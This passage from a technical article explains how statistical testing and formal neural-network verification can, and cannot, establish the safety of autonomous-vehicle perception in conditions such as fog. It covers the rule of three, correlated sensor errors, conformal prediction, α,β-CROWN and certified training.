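Sato and colleagues suggest detecting the attack instead of resisting it, because flooding a lidar leaves a distinctive random pattern of points. The car could then slow down, as it should when fog blinds a sensor. They haven't tested this. It would also let an attacker stop cars at will, but that is much less dangerous than hiding a pedestrian.

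A successful attack on a real car proves that the error is possible under those conditions, but a failed attack proves much less. Three failures in three runs, as in 28 of Wang and colleagues' combinations, are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. More runs would narrow that range for the same pattern, but would not show whether a more effective pattern exists or whether an attacker who had obtained the car maker's network could design one.

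## Statistics: what a finite number of tests can establish

An attack that fails in three runs could still have a 63% success rate, because an attack with that rate has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing three times in a row. Safety tests involve the same calculation, with far rarer system failures and far more runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%, and the largest p that remains is the 95% upper bound:

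(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the target for the lane-keeping car, testers therefore need about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to cover those hours. For the looser target of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, they would take six months. To show the stricter rate for fog alone, testers would need 300 million hours in fog. If 2% of driving hours are foggy, they would have to drive 15 billion hours in total.

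Accepting lower confidence shortens the test. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review of ways to reduce test driving, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note that an example in ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence. At that level the test needs only 1.1/p trials, but a system exactly at the limit would pass a third of the time.

Three times the reference distance is also a minimum, and a good car will often fail such a test. German motorways had 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, so the rule requires 2.7 billion kilometres without a death. A widely cited estimate for motorways is 6.62 billion test kilometres, ten times the average distance between fatal accidents in older statistics. The longer distance makes a good car more likely to pass. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering three times the reference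 distance without a fatal accident. Over ten times the reference distance, a car can have up to four fatal accidents and still pass at 95% confidence, and the same car would pass 44% of the time.

Smaller improvements take even longer to prove. The research institute RAND estimated that showing a car is 20% safer than American drivers would take about 5 billion miles of driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates that a car at that level would have about 43 fatalities over that distance. RAND concludes that even new test methods may not establish the safety of autonomous vehicles with certainty.

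These figures count crashes, which are easy to notice. Perception errors can go unnoticed unless someone labels the data, because nothing happens when the system misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimated the cost of testing a perception system directly against a target at least ten times stricter than human driving. In the most favourable case, testers need 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would cost €1.16 trillion, or a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Even this estimate assumes that frames are independent once the car has moved ten metres. That is generous in fog, which can last for kilometres, and Patel and Jung's recordings showed how few independent cases a long recording may contain.

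### What a software update does to the count

Strictly, a software update resets the count to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. A developer who updates a network every month cannot collect 300 million hours on one version.

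Replaying recorded sensor data through the new software recovers much of the loss. This suits perception well, because the new detector receives what the sensors recorded. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that replay needs validation and works only while the hardware stays the same, since a different or repositioned camera would have recorded different data. Replay also loses value when developers use the recordings to fix errors. If a detector missed a cyclist in the rain and they retrain it on that scene, its success on the same scene is weak evidence that it will detect other cyclists in the rain.

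If a failure occurs just before the end of a test, the tester may also be tempted to drive a little further until the numbers look acceptable. Each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck, so the test no longer provides 95% confidence. Sequential tests allow continuous checking, but their rules have to be fixed in advance, and they rarely shorten the minimum distance.

### Two sensors that fail together

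Splitting the target over several sensors promises the largest saving. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car brakes if either one reports the pedestrian. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million cases

Testing this directly would take 300 million cases. Testing each sensor separately takes about 37,000, including a small allowance for making two claims at once. According to Betschinske and colleagues, an annex to ISO 21448 permits this kind of argument if the sensors share no way of failing.

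Suppose that heavy fog hides one pedestrian in 20,000 from both sensors, and that other causes account for the rest of their misses. Each sensor still misses one in 10,000, so its own test results look the same. But the two now miss together at least once in 20,000 cases, which is 5,000 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Even if fog hid only one pedestrian in a million from both, they would miss together about 100 times as often as predicted.

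Gottschalk and colleagues express this with the correlation ρ between the two sensors' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the sensors always fail together. For a small miss rate p,

chance that both miss ≈ ρp + p²

With p = 1/10,000, the fog that hides one pedestrian in a million corresponds to a correlation of 0.01. In most fields, people would call two quantities with a correlation that small unrelated.

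Measured correlations are much higher. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. From their results we can calculate how often both would have missed an object if their errors were independent:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
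|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The correlation is about 0.40 over all objects and 0.16 within 10 metres. Distance explains part of the overall figure, because far objects are hard for both sensors to detect, as objects in fog would be. Within 10 metres, joint misses are still 1.8 times as common as they would be if the two sensors' misses were independent. These detectors miss far more than one object in 10,000, and the correlation could be different for better ones. Cao and colleagues left out weather because their data describe it only for a whole scene, so the table doesn't show how much fog or snow would add to the correlation.

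Using different networks doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten letters. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 with shared training data and 0.58 with separate data, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. Five networks that each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle had an average error correlation of about 0.25. These are toy problems, but they suggest that varying the view reduces shared errors more than varying the network does. Camera and radar errors should be even less correlated in fog, which barely affects radar.

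Some causes affect every sensor, regardless of how it physically works. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives two examples. A software fault can freeze or delay the sensor data before the car combines it, and a calibration fault can shift the sensors' positions relative to each other while each sensor still appears to work normally.

Testers could try to prove that the correlation is low enough, but Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as the direct test. In the example, the correlation would have to be around 1/10,000, and confirming a value that low takes roughly 300 million cases. The reduction in test data therefore comes entirely from assuming independence, and a good argument for that assumption has to be based on how the sensors work.

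Redundancy also increases false alarms if either sensor can trigger the brakes, because the car then reacts to each sensor's false detections. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms rarer, but the car then misses a pedestrian if either sensor does.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Before a road test begins, testers have some evidence about the car, such as simulation results or experience with a previous model. Bayesian statistics turns this evidence into a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. The test results then update those probabilities.

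The choice of prior can shorten a test without adding any evidence. Betschinske and colleagues discuss two priors meant to represent ignorance. One treats all failure rates as equally likely and gives the familiar upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. The other, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight near zero and lowers the bound to 1.9/n. They recommend the first unless there is an accepted method for including actual prior knowledge.

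In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied this method to self-driving cars.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 10⁻⁸. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁹ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁸. After 83 million hours without a failure, a car with the lower rate had a 92% chance of such a record (e^−0.083), and a car with the higher rate had a 44% chance (e^−0.83). The assessor's confidence is then

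0.9 × 0.92 / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) = 0.95

This takes 83 million hours instead of 300 million, but the driving only raises confidence from 90% to 95%. If the initial 90% came from a car with older software or from tests in clear weather, the 95% may not apply to the current software or to other weather.

A single failure can also reduce the assessor's confidence to zero, and no amount of further driving restores it. The assessor's statement doesn't rule out a perfect system, so once a failure has happened, the most pessimistic prior is one that puts the whole 90% on a failure rate of zero. The failure rules out that rate, leaving only the possibility that the system is bad. To avoid this, the assessor has to justify a lower limit above zero on the failure rate.

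*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a less detailed failure log can support a more optimistic safety claim. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned action. If the log records only that the monitor failed once, an assessor who assumes a lower limit on the total failure rate can regain 95% confidence after enough further driving. If the log shows that the failure was a missed hazard, confidence under the same assumptions stays at zero however much further the car drives, unless the assessor can also justify separate lower limits for missed hazards and false alarms. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that successive decisions are at best approximately independent.

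### Extrapolating from near misses

Crashes are rare, but near misses happen often enough to be counted. Engineers use *extreme value theory*, which describes how quickly the tail of a distribution thins out, to estimate how often a near miss would become a crash.

Suppose the time to collision falls below 1 second once every 100 hours, and that each further 0.1 seconds halves the frequency. A collision, at 0 seconds, is ten halvings away:

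100 hours × 2¹⁰ ≈ 100,000 hours

This estimate doesn't require observing a crash, but it is very sensitive to the factor per step. If the true factor is 1.8, a crash happens every 36,000 hours, and if it is 2.2, every 266,000 hours. A difference in slope that would be hard to see in the near misses therefore changes the estimated time between crashes by a factor of seven. Real analyses fit a more flexible curve, which can also bend, making the extrapolation even more sensitive.

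Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which the method predicted collision rates in line with traffic statistics, using far less ordinary driving than a direct test would take. However, the predictions depended strongly on which measure of danger the researchers chose. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), a model fitted to data from Waymo's vehicles overestimated the number of severe near misses and underestimated the number of mild ones. Overestimating severe near misses errs on the side of safety, but it means the curve had the wrong shape at the severe end, which is the part that matters.

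For perception, the method depends on the doubtful assumption that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but not for one that normally detects pedestrians at 40 metres and, in rare cases, doesn't detect them at all. The timing of that car's successful stops, even thousands of them, doesn't show how likely it is to miss a pedestrian entirely.

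A vehicle's own data can also omit its perception failures. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles that calculated time to collision from the perception data of autonomous vehicles. If a vehicle's perception system misses a pedestrian, its data will contain no near miss with that pedestrian. Roadside sensors would avoid this problem.

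### Conformal prediction, step by step

The methods so far estimate how often a system fails. *Conformal prediction* instead bounds the size of an error with a chosen probability. It works for any network and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

Suppose engineers want a limit on how far a camera misjudges the distance to a pedestrian:

1. They record 19 separate approaches to a pedestrian whose true position they know, and note the largest error in each.
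2. They sort the 19 errors. The three largest are 1.9, 2.4 and 4.1 metres.
3. They choose a coverage, such as 90%, and calculate the rank (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18.
4. The 18th smallest error, 2.4 metres, becomes the limit.

If the next approach is of the same kind as the others, the probability that its error will be at most 2.4 metres is at least 90%. This is because its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and 18 of those places are at or below the 2.4-metre limit.

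For 95% coverage, the limit is the 19th error, 4.1 metres. For 99% coverage, the rank is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the method gives no finite limit. A finite limit would take at least 99 approaches. Conformal prediction would still need about 100 million approaches to give a limit that fails only once in 100 million.

The "same kind" condition is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases must make no statistical difference. Frames from one drive don't meet this condition, which is why the example uses one error per approach. Summer approaches aren't exchangeable with winter ones either.

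Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average. Suppose 4% of approaches take place in snow. If the limit holds in 98% of the other approaches and in only 23% of the snowy ones, overall coverage is still

0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.23 = 0.95

The guarantee is correct, and the limit is nearly useless in snow.

### Limits for each condition or state

One remedy is to calibrate separately for each condition. If engineers calibrate using only snowy approaches, they get a limit that covers at least 95% of similar snowy approaches. This requires at least 19 snowy approaches, and many more for a stable limit. The car also has to detect snow, or it will apply the limit for clear weather.

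*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead sets limits on perception error that vary with the vehicle's state. One of its two tests uses a one-tenth-scale model racing car taking a corner in a corridor. A neural network and a filter use lidar to estimate the car's heading and position relative to an ideal line. Most of the large errors occur near the corner, so a single limit for the whole corridor would be far too loose on the straights.

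The study simulated 4,000 runs of five seconds each. A search program used 1,000 runs to divide the corridor into regions, and another 1,000 runs provided the data for setting each region's limit. Each run's score was its largest error within the region, so correlation between neighbouring moments did not invalidate the limits. The total failure allowance of 5% was split equally among nine regions, so each region's limit could fail in at most 0.56% of runs. Adding up the shares is cautious because the 5% total holds even if failures in different regions never occur in the same run.

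On the 2,000 remaining runs, the errors stayed within the limits 97.5% of the time, against a target of 95%. Geng and colleagues then calculated every position the car could reach if its errors stayed within the limits. All of these positions were at least 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 centimetres for the best competing method, which varies the limit over time. The gain is small, and the calculation took 212 hours for one corner.

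The other test, a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill, showed a clearer benefit. The calculated range of positions was 21% smaller than with the competing method. The test used camera images blurred to imitate poor conditions, which the network had not seen in training. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the result applies to bad conditions that are known at calibration. It doesn't show that a limit calibrated on sharp images would still hold on blurred ones.

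In principle, engineers could treat visibility as another state and give each visibility range its own limit and share of the allowance. They would need enough recordings in every range and a reliable way for the car to measure visibility. Even then, the guarantee would fall far short of a safety target, since a 95% limit may fail in one run out of 20.

### Why tests can't give a maximum

Ranking also gives the chance that the next error will be the largest so far. After 999 exchangeable approaches, that chance is 1 in 1,000, and more testing lowers it but never to zero. Ranking doesn't limit how large the new error could be. If the previous largest was 4.1 metres, the new one could be 4.2 metres or 40.

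Tests can establish an error rate for a stated mix of conditions. Consider a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in clear weather and one in 1,000 in snow. In a city where 1% of encounters happen in snow, it misses about one in 50,000. The same detector misses about one in 4,800 in a city where 20% do. Reporting the two rates separately, rather than as a single average, lets anyone recalculate the total for another city. The snow rate still applies only to snow like that in the test, and setting a limit on the size of an error requires a method other than counting errors.

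## Mathematical proof: how a bound is computed and why detectors resist it

A mathematical proof can limit the size of an error because it covers a whole disturbance set at once. For a photograph of a pedestrian in which each pixel value may change by up to 1%, the claim to prove has the form

f(x) ≥ 0.5 for every image x in the set

Here f is the detector's confidence that the pedestrian is present, and 0.5 is the detection threshold. There are too many possible images to test one by one. Even if each of the three million values in a one-megapixel colour photograph could only go up, go down or stay the same, there would be 3^3,000,000 versions. A program called a verifier instead calculates limits on what the network can output for the whole set.

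### A bound worked out by hand

Many networks consist largely of neurons that add up weighted inputs and apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Two such neurons make a small network:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

Until x reaches 0.5, the second term is 0 and y equals x. After that, both terms grow at the same rate and y stays at 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5.

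The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The first term lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the computed bound on their difference runs from 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 to 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct, but three times as wide as the true range. Its upper end combines the largest first term with the smallest second term, and no single x produces both.

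Cutting the range of x into pieces and bounding each piece separately reduces the mismatch:

| Pieces | Bound on y for each piece | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5; 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.25; 0.25 to 0.5; 0.25 to 0.75; 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 |

With an even number n of equal pieces, the upper bound is 0.5 + 1/n, so ten pieces are enough to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Splitting becomes impractical with many inputs. A tiny colour image of 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 values, and cutting each value's range in half gives 2^8,112 pieces.

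### Lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxation avoids much of this cutting by expressing the bounds as straight lines that still depend on x. It is the basis of a family of methods called CROWN. In the example, ReLU(x) is simply x, because x is never negative. The second ReLU has a bend at x = 0.5, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. The upper line, 0.5x, runs from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1. The lower line is x − 0.5, since a ReLU is never smaller than its input. Subtracting these lines from x gives

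x − 0.5x ≤ y ≤ x − (x − 0.5)

The left side is 0.5x, which is at least 0, and the right side is 0.5. The bound is exact without any cutting, because x cancels on the right.

The choice of line affects how tight the bound is. A flat line at 0 also lies below the second ReLU, but it only gives y ≤ x, so the upper bound is 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes to make the bound as tight as possible. It won the latest annual competition for such programs, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

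Adjusting the slopes can tighten the bound only so far. If the first term in the example is changed to ReLU(x − 0.25), the true range of y is 0 to 0.25. Both neurons now have a bend, and even the best possible lines give −0.125 to 0.375, because the method encloses each neuron separately and ignores that both depend on the same x. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. More computing time doesn't help unless the verifier also splits the problem or adds constraints that link several neurons, and α,β-CROWN does both.

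### Splitting the problem

*Branch and bound* combines the lines with splitting. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The verifier calculates a quick bound. If it is good enough, the proof is complete.
2. If not, the verifier picks one ReLU and creates two cases, one in which its input is negative and one in which it isn't. In each case, that ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation.
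3. The verifier bounds each case and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose.
4. The proof succeeds when the bound is good enough in every case.

In the changed example, one split at x = 0.5 restores the exact range. When x is above 0.5, y is always 0.25. When x is below 0.5, the second term is 0 and the upper line for the first term reaches only 0.25. But k successive splits can produce 2^k cases, and a large network has millions of neurons.

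Exact solvers give each ReLU a yes-or-no variable and solve the whole problem with a general optimisation program. With unlimited time they always reach an answer, but in practice they only work for small networks.

### "Unsafe" and "not proved"

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) labels a verifier's three possible results SAT, UNSAT and TIMEOUT. The labels are easy to misread because the verifier looks for an input that breaks the rule. SAT means it found one, so the network is unsafe. UNSAT means no such input exists, so the claim is proved. TIMEOUT means the verifier ran out of time before it could establish either result.

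Suppose the limit for the original example is 0.4. The input x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5, a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. If the limit is 0.6, the claim is true, but interval arithmetic without cutting can't prove it because its upper bound is 1. A report that a detector is "verified on 60% of images" could therefore mean that the detector fails on the other 40%, that the verifier ran out of time on them, or a mixture of the two.

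Verifiers cannot entirely avoid running out of time, because the verification problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLUs. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known method that always finds one or rules one out can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. This result concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. One test in the 2026 competition consisted of 100 logic puzzles of the type used to prove such hardness results, rewritten as ReLU networks, and four verifiers solved all of them.

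### What makes detectors harder

Camera images are far larger than the inputs that the networks in most proofs can take, and each layer of a deep network makes the bounds from the previous layer looser. If the looseness grows by 20% per layer, it is about 38 times as large after 20 layers.

Attention layers, which many recent detectors use to relate distant parts of an image, cause a different problem because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If two such quantities each lie between −1 and 1, a bound that treats them separately puts their product between −1 and 1 as well. But if the two are always equal, their product is a square and can't be negative, so the bound is wider than necessary.

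A detector's final steps are harder still to bound. To prove that a predicted box stays close to the true one, a verifier has to bound intersection over union, the overlap score that testers use to match boxes. In a simplified case where boxes have only a width, suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 and the predicted one from 0 to somewhere between 8 and 12. The shared part is then 8 to 10 long and the combined part 10 to 12. Dividing the smallest shared part by the largest combined part gives a lower bound of 8/12 = 0.67. But those two extremes can't occur together, because the first requires the predicted box to end at 8 and the second requires it to end at 12, so the overlap score never falls below 0.8. *VerifIoU* (2024) compared bounding the score step by step with bounding it as a whole, for a network that draws one box around a runway, and found an overall benefit from bounding it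 as a whole.

A road scene has many boxes, and their number varies. Detectors usually produce several boxes around each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and deletes those that overlap it too much. If two boxes have confidences of 0.80 and 0.79, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order and change which one is kept. When two pedestrians overlap in the image, suppression can also delete the only box around one of them. The output then jumps from two objects to one, so a smooth bound on the network's raw numbers isn't a bound on the final list. *VerifIoU* leaves non-maximum suppression to future work, and *LipSSD* (2026), a study of detectors designed to resist attacks, concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detectors and data sets.

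Combining sensors also makes verification harder. Fog weakens the camera's contrast and the lidar's echoes together, so a disturbance set that lets them vary separately includes impossible combinations, such as a clear image with a blinded lidar, and the network must be proved correct on those too. Fog also removes lidar points, which changes the number of inputs. *COMMIT* (2024) uses random sampling instead of bounding the network's calculations. For a system that combines sensors, it gives a probabilistic certificate, rather than a proof, of a lower limit on the overlap between the predicted and true three-dimensional boxes.

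### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

The competition gives every tool the same networks and claims, with a time limit for each claim. It included three detectors, two of them in benchmarks from 2023, and no segmentation network (a network that labels every pixel). The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on those detectors and on three groups of image classifiers:

| Network | Input | Disturbance | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
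|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLO detector | 52 × 52 pixels | Small pixel changes, size not stated | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO detector | Not stated | Only two numbers vary | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace detector | 640 × 640 pixels | Not stated | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16 classifier | 224 × 224 pixels | From one pixel to all of them, size not stated | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers | 32 × 32 pixels | 1/255 of the brightness range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
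| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 1 to 15 brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tool proved 92% of the claims about the YOLO network, many of them in just over two seconds, but the network is a much smaller version of YOLOv2 and its images are tiny. With a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 40 metres away would be about two pixels tall. The claim is also weaker than a safety requirement. It is met if at least one of the network's 845 candidate boxes still reports the right object with enough confidence before non-maximum suppression, regardless of how many false detections there are.

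The Collins Aerospace detector takes much larger images, closer to those from a real camera, and has 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to each of the six claims about it, so the competition produced no proof for a detector of that size.

A large network is not necessarily hard to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 claims in less than 30 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each, close to the time limit.

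The vision transformers, which use attention, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, yet 77 of the 200 claims remained undecided, a success rate of 61.5%. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary images, because the benchmark excludes images that a simple method could verify and those for which an attack succeeded. Excluding the successful attacks also makes false proofs hard to notice. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 claims in about a second each. On other tests, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so its perfect score here is suspect.

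The traffic-sign classifiers did worst. Two of the three get more than 95% of ordinary German signs right, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for 80% of the claims and proved none. These networks restrict their weights to +1 and −1 to save computing power, so the result may not apply to other sign classifiers.

Verifiers can have bugs. In the competition's main part, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Rounding is one source of error, because the mathematics is based on exact numbers and computers use rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to output a proof that a separate program can check.

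### No formula for fog or for a pedestrian

Even with a perfect verifier, someone has to define the disturbance set. The usual choice is a ball containing every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, or 0.4% of the brightness range.

Fog is far outside such a ball. With a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 9% of the contrast. If the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.1 and the fog a brightness of 0.6, the coat appears in the image as

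0.09 × 0.1 + 0.91 × 0.6 = 0.56

The change is 0.46, more than a hundred times the transformers' ε.

Enlarging the ball doesn't solve the problem. At ε = 0.5, the ball around any photograph contains a uniform mid-grey image. The balls around a photograph with a pedestrian and one of an empty road therefore both contain this image, and a detector's output on it can't be correct for both photographs. A ball large enough to turn day into night also contains images of random speckle that no camera on a road would record, and the proof would fail because of them.

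Proving that a detector finds every pedestrian would require a mathematical description of all images that show one, and nobody has such a description. Verifiers therefore start from a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the detector's answer stays the same for images close to it. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that verification concentrates on this local property, and that the black-box nature of networks prevents a global guarantee of correctness. Because each proof covers only one photograph and the images close to it, how well the photographs represent the pedestrians that the car will meet is still a statistical question.

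### Disturbance sets with a few parameters

Real disturbances often depend on only a few numbers. If the distance d to everything in the picture is known, a simple model of haze changes each pixel from its clear value J to

J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

where A is the brightness of the fog and β its density. Only β and perhaps A vary, although millions of pixels change. Engineers can attach this formula to the front of the network as an extra layer, so that the verifier has to deal with one or two inputs instead of millions. They can treat brightness and contrast similarly with two numbers, and motion blur with a length and a direction. Such a proof covers only fog that follows the formula, which leaves out patchy fog, glowing headlights and drops on the lens.

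Camera angle is another natural choice because a bump in the road or a slightly loose mounting can shift every edge in the image, changing many pixels from black to white. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas for how a flat object, such as a traffic sign, appears from a different position or angle. For each pixel, the method samples the brightness at several angles and fits straight lines above and below the results. The true brightness might still cross these lines between samples, so the method calculates how fast the brightness can change, moves the lines far enough apart to rule out a crossing, and passes them to a verifier.

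They used 100 images each of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). These are the shares for which they could prove that the answer stays correct:

| Camera movement | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

The traffic-sign networks also scored zero when the camera moved by up to a metre in any direction. The verifier accounts for part of this failure, because 178 of the traffic-sign runs timed out. The range of movement also matters a great deal. For the digits, the certified share fell from 76% for a yaw of up to 1° to zero for a yaw of up to 10°. A network that judges whether a runway is visible did poorly even for small movements. Durand and colleagues could certify it on 16% of images for shifts of 10 centimetres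 and on 1% for rotations of 1°.

The formulas for a change of camera position work for flat objects such as signs and road markings, but not for pedestrians, who aren't flat and can hide things behind them. This problem doesn't arise when the camera only rotates, because rotation changes the image in the same way whatever the scene contains. The MetaRoom benchmark handles three-dimensional indoor scenes by using a dense point cloud of each room. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 claims, but the camera moved by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

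For disturbances without a usable formula, researchers can train a network to imitate them and then verify it together with the perception network. One competition benchmark does this for a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. A generator network draws the camera image from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. Of 21 claims that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. The same method could cover rain or snow, given a good enough generator.

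A counterexample may come from an error in the generator rather than the detector, for example if the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance. A successful proof applies only to images that the generator can draw, and nobody can prove that these cover every way real rain can look. Detectors' scores in simulated fog have already been a poor guide to their scores in real fog, so a proof about simulated fog is a poor guide too.

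### Smoothing: a certificate based on random noise

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image only slightly alters the mixture of noisy copies, so a clear majority can't disappear. If the noise has a strength of σ and the network gives the same answer for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, that answer is certain to remain the most common one for any change smaller than

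R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, which is 2.33 for 99%. If σ is a quarter of the brightness range, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. R measures the total size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values.

*LipSSD* describes a variant called median smoothing, which uses the median of each box coordinate instead of the most common answer. If the change to the image is no larger than σ, the median for the changed image must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy results for the original image. Unlike most verifiers, the method gives guarantees for both the positions and the classes of a detector's boxes.

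The tester has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate is not a proof. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99% requires the network to give the same answer on about 690 copies in a row, and one certificate in a thousand may still be wrong. At ten frames per second, the car would have to run its detector 6,900 times per second, and the certificate applies only to this slower, noisier system. The advantage over a conformal limit, which holds on average over future scenes, is that a valid smoothing certificate covers the worst change within R for this particular image.

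The covered changes are tiny compared with weather. A light haze that changes every value in a one-megapixel colour image by a tenth of the brightness range has a total size of

0.1 × √3,000,000 = 173

This is about 300 times the certified 0.58. Stronger noise would increase R, but it would also hide small and distant objects, which are already the hardest to detect.

### Training a network to be provable

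Instead of waiting for better verifiers, developers can train networks that are easier to verify. During this *certified training*, the software calculates bounds on the output for a ball around each training image and penalises the network when the bounds allow a wrong answer. The network learns to keep its bounds tight as well as to classify images. Konstantin Kaulen supplied the competition with six classifiers trained in this way, and checked each of them on 10,000 test images. These are the results for four of them:

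| Images and ε | Network | Correct on ordinary images | Proved correct for the whole ball | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The ordinarily trained network in the experiment by Madry and colleagues classified 95% of such small photographs correctly. Certified training lowers that accuracy by about 10 percentage points for an ε of 2/255 and by almost 40 for 8/255. A car maker would have to accept more mistakes on clear days in return for a guarantee against changes that people can barely see. Adversarial training also made classifiers worse in fog, and certified training against small pixel changes might do the same.

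The first two rows also show that undecided cases can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. The standard network has the higher proved share, but if all the undecided cases are safe, the wide network is more robust, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

### Will proof scale to full detectors?

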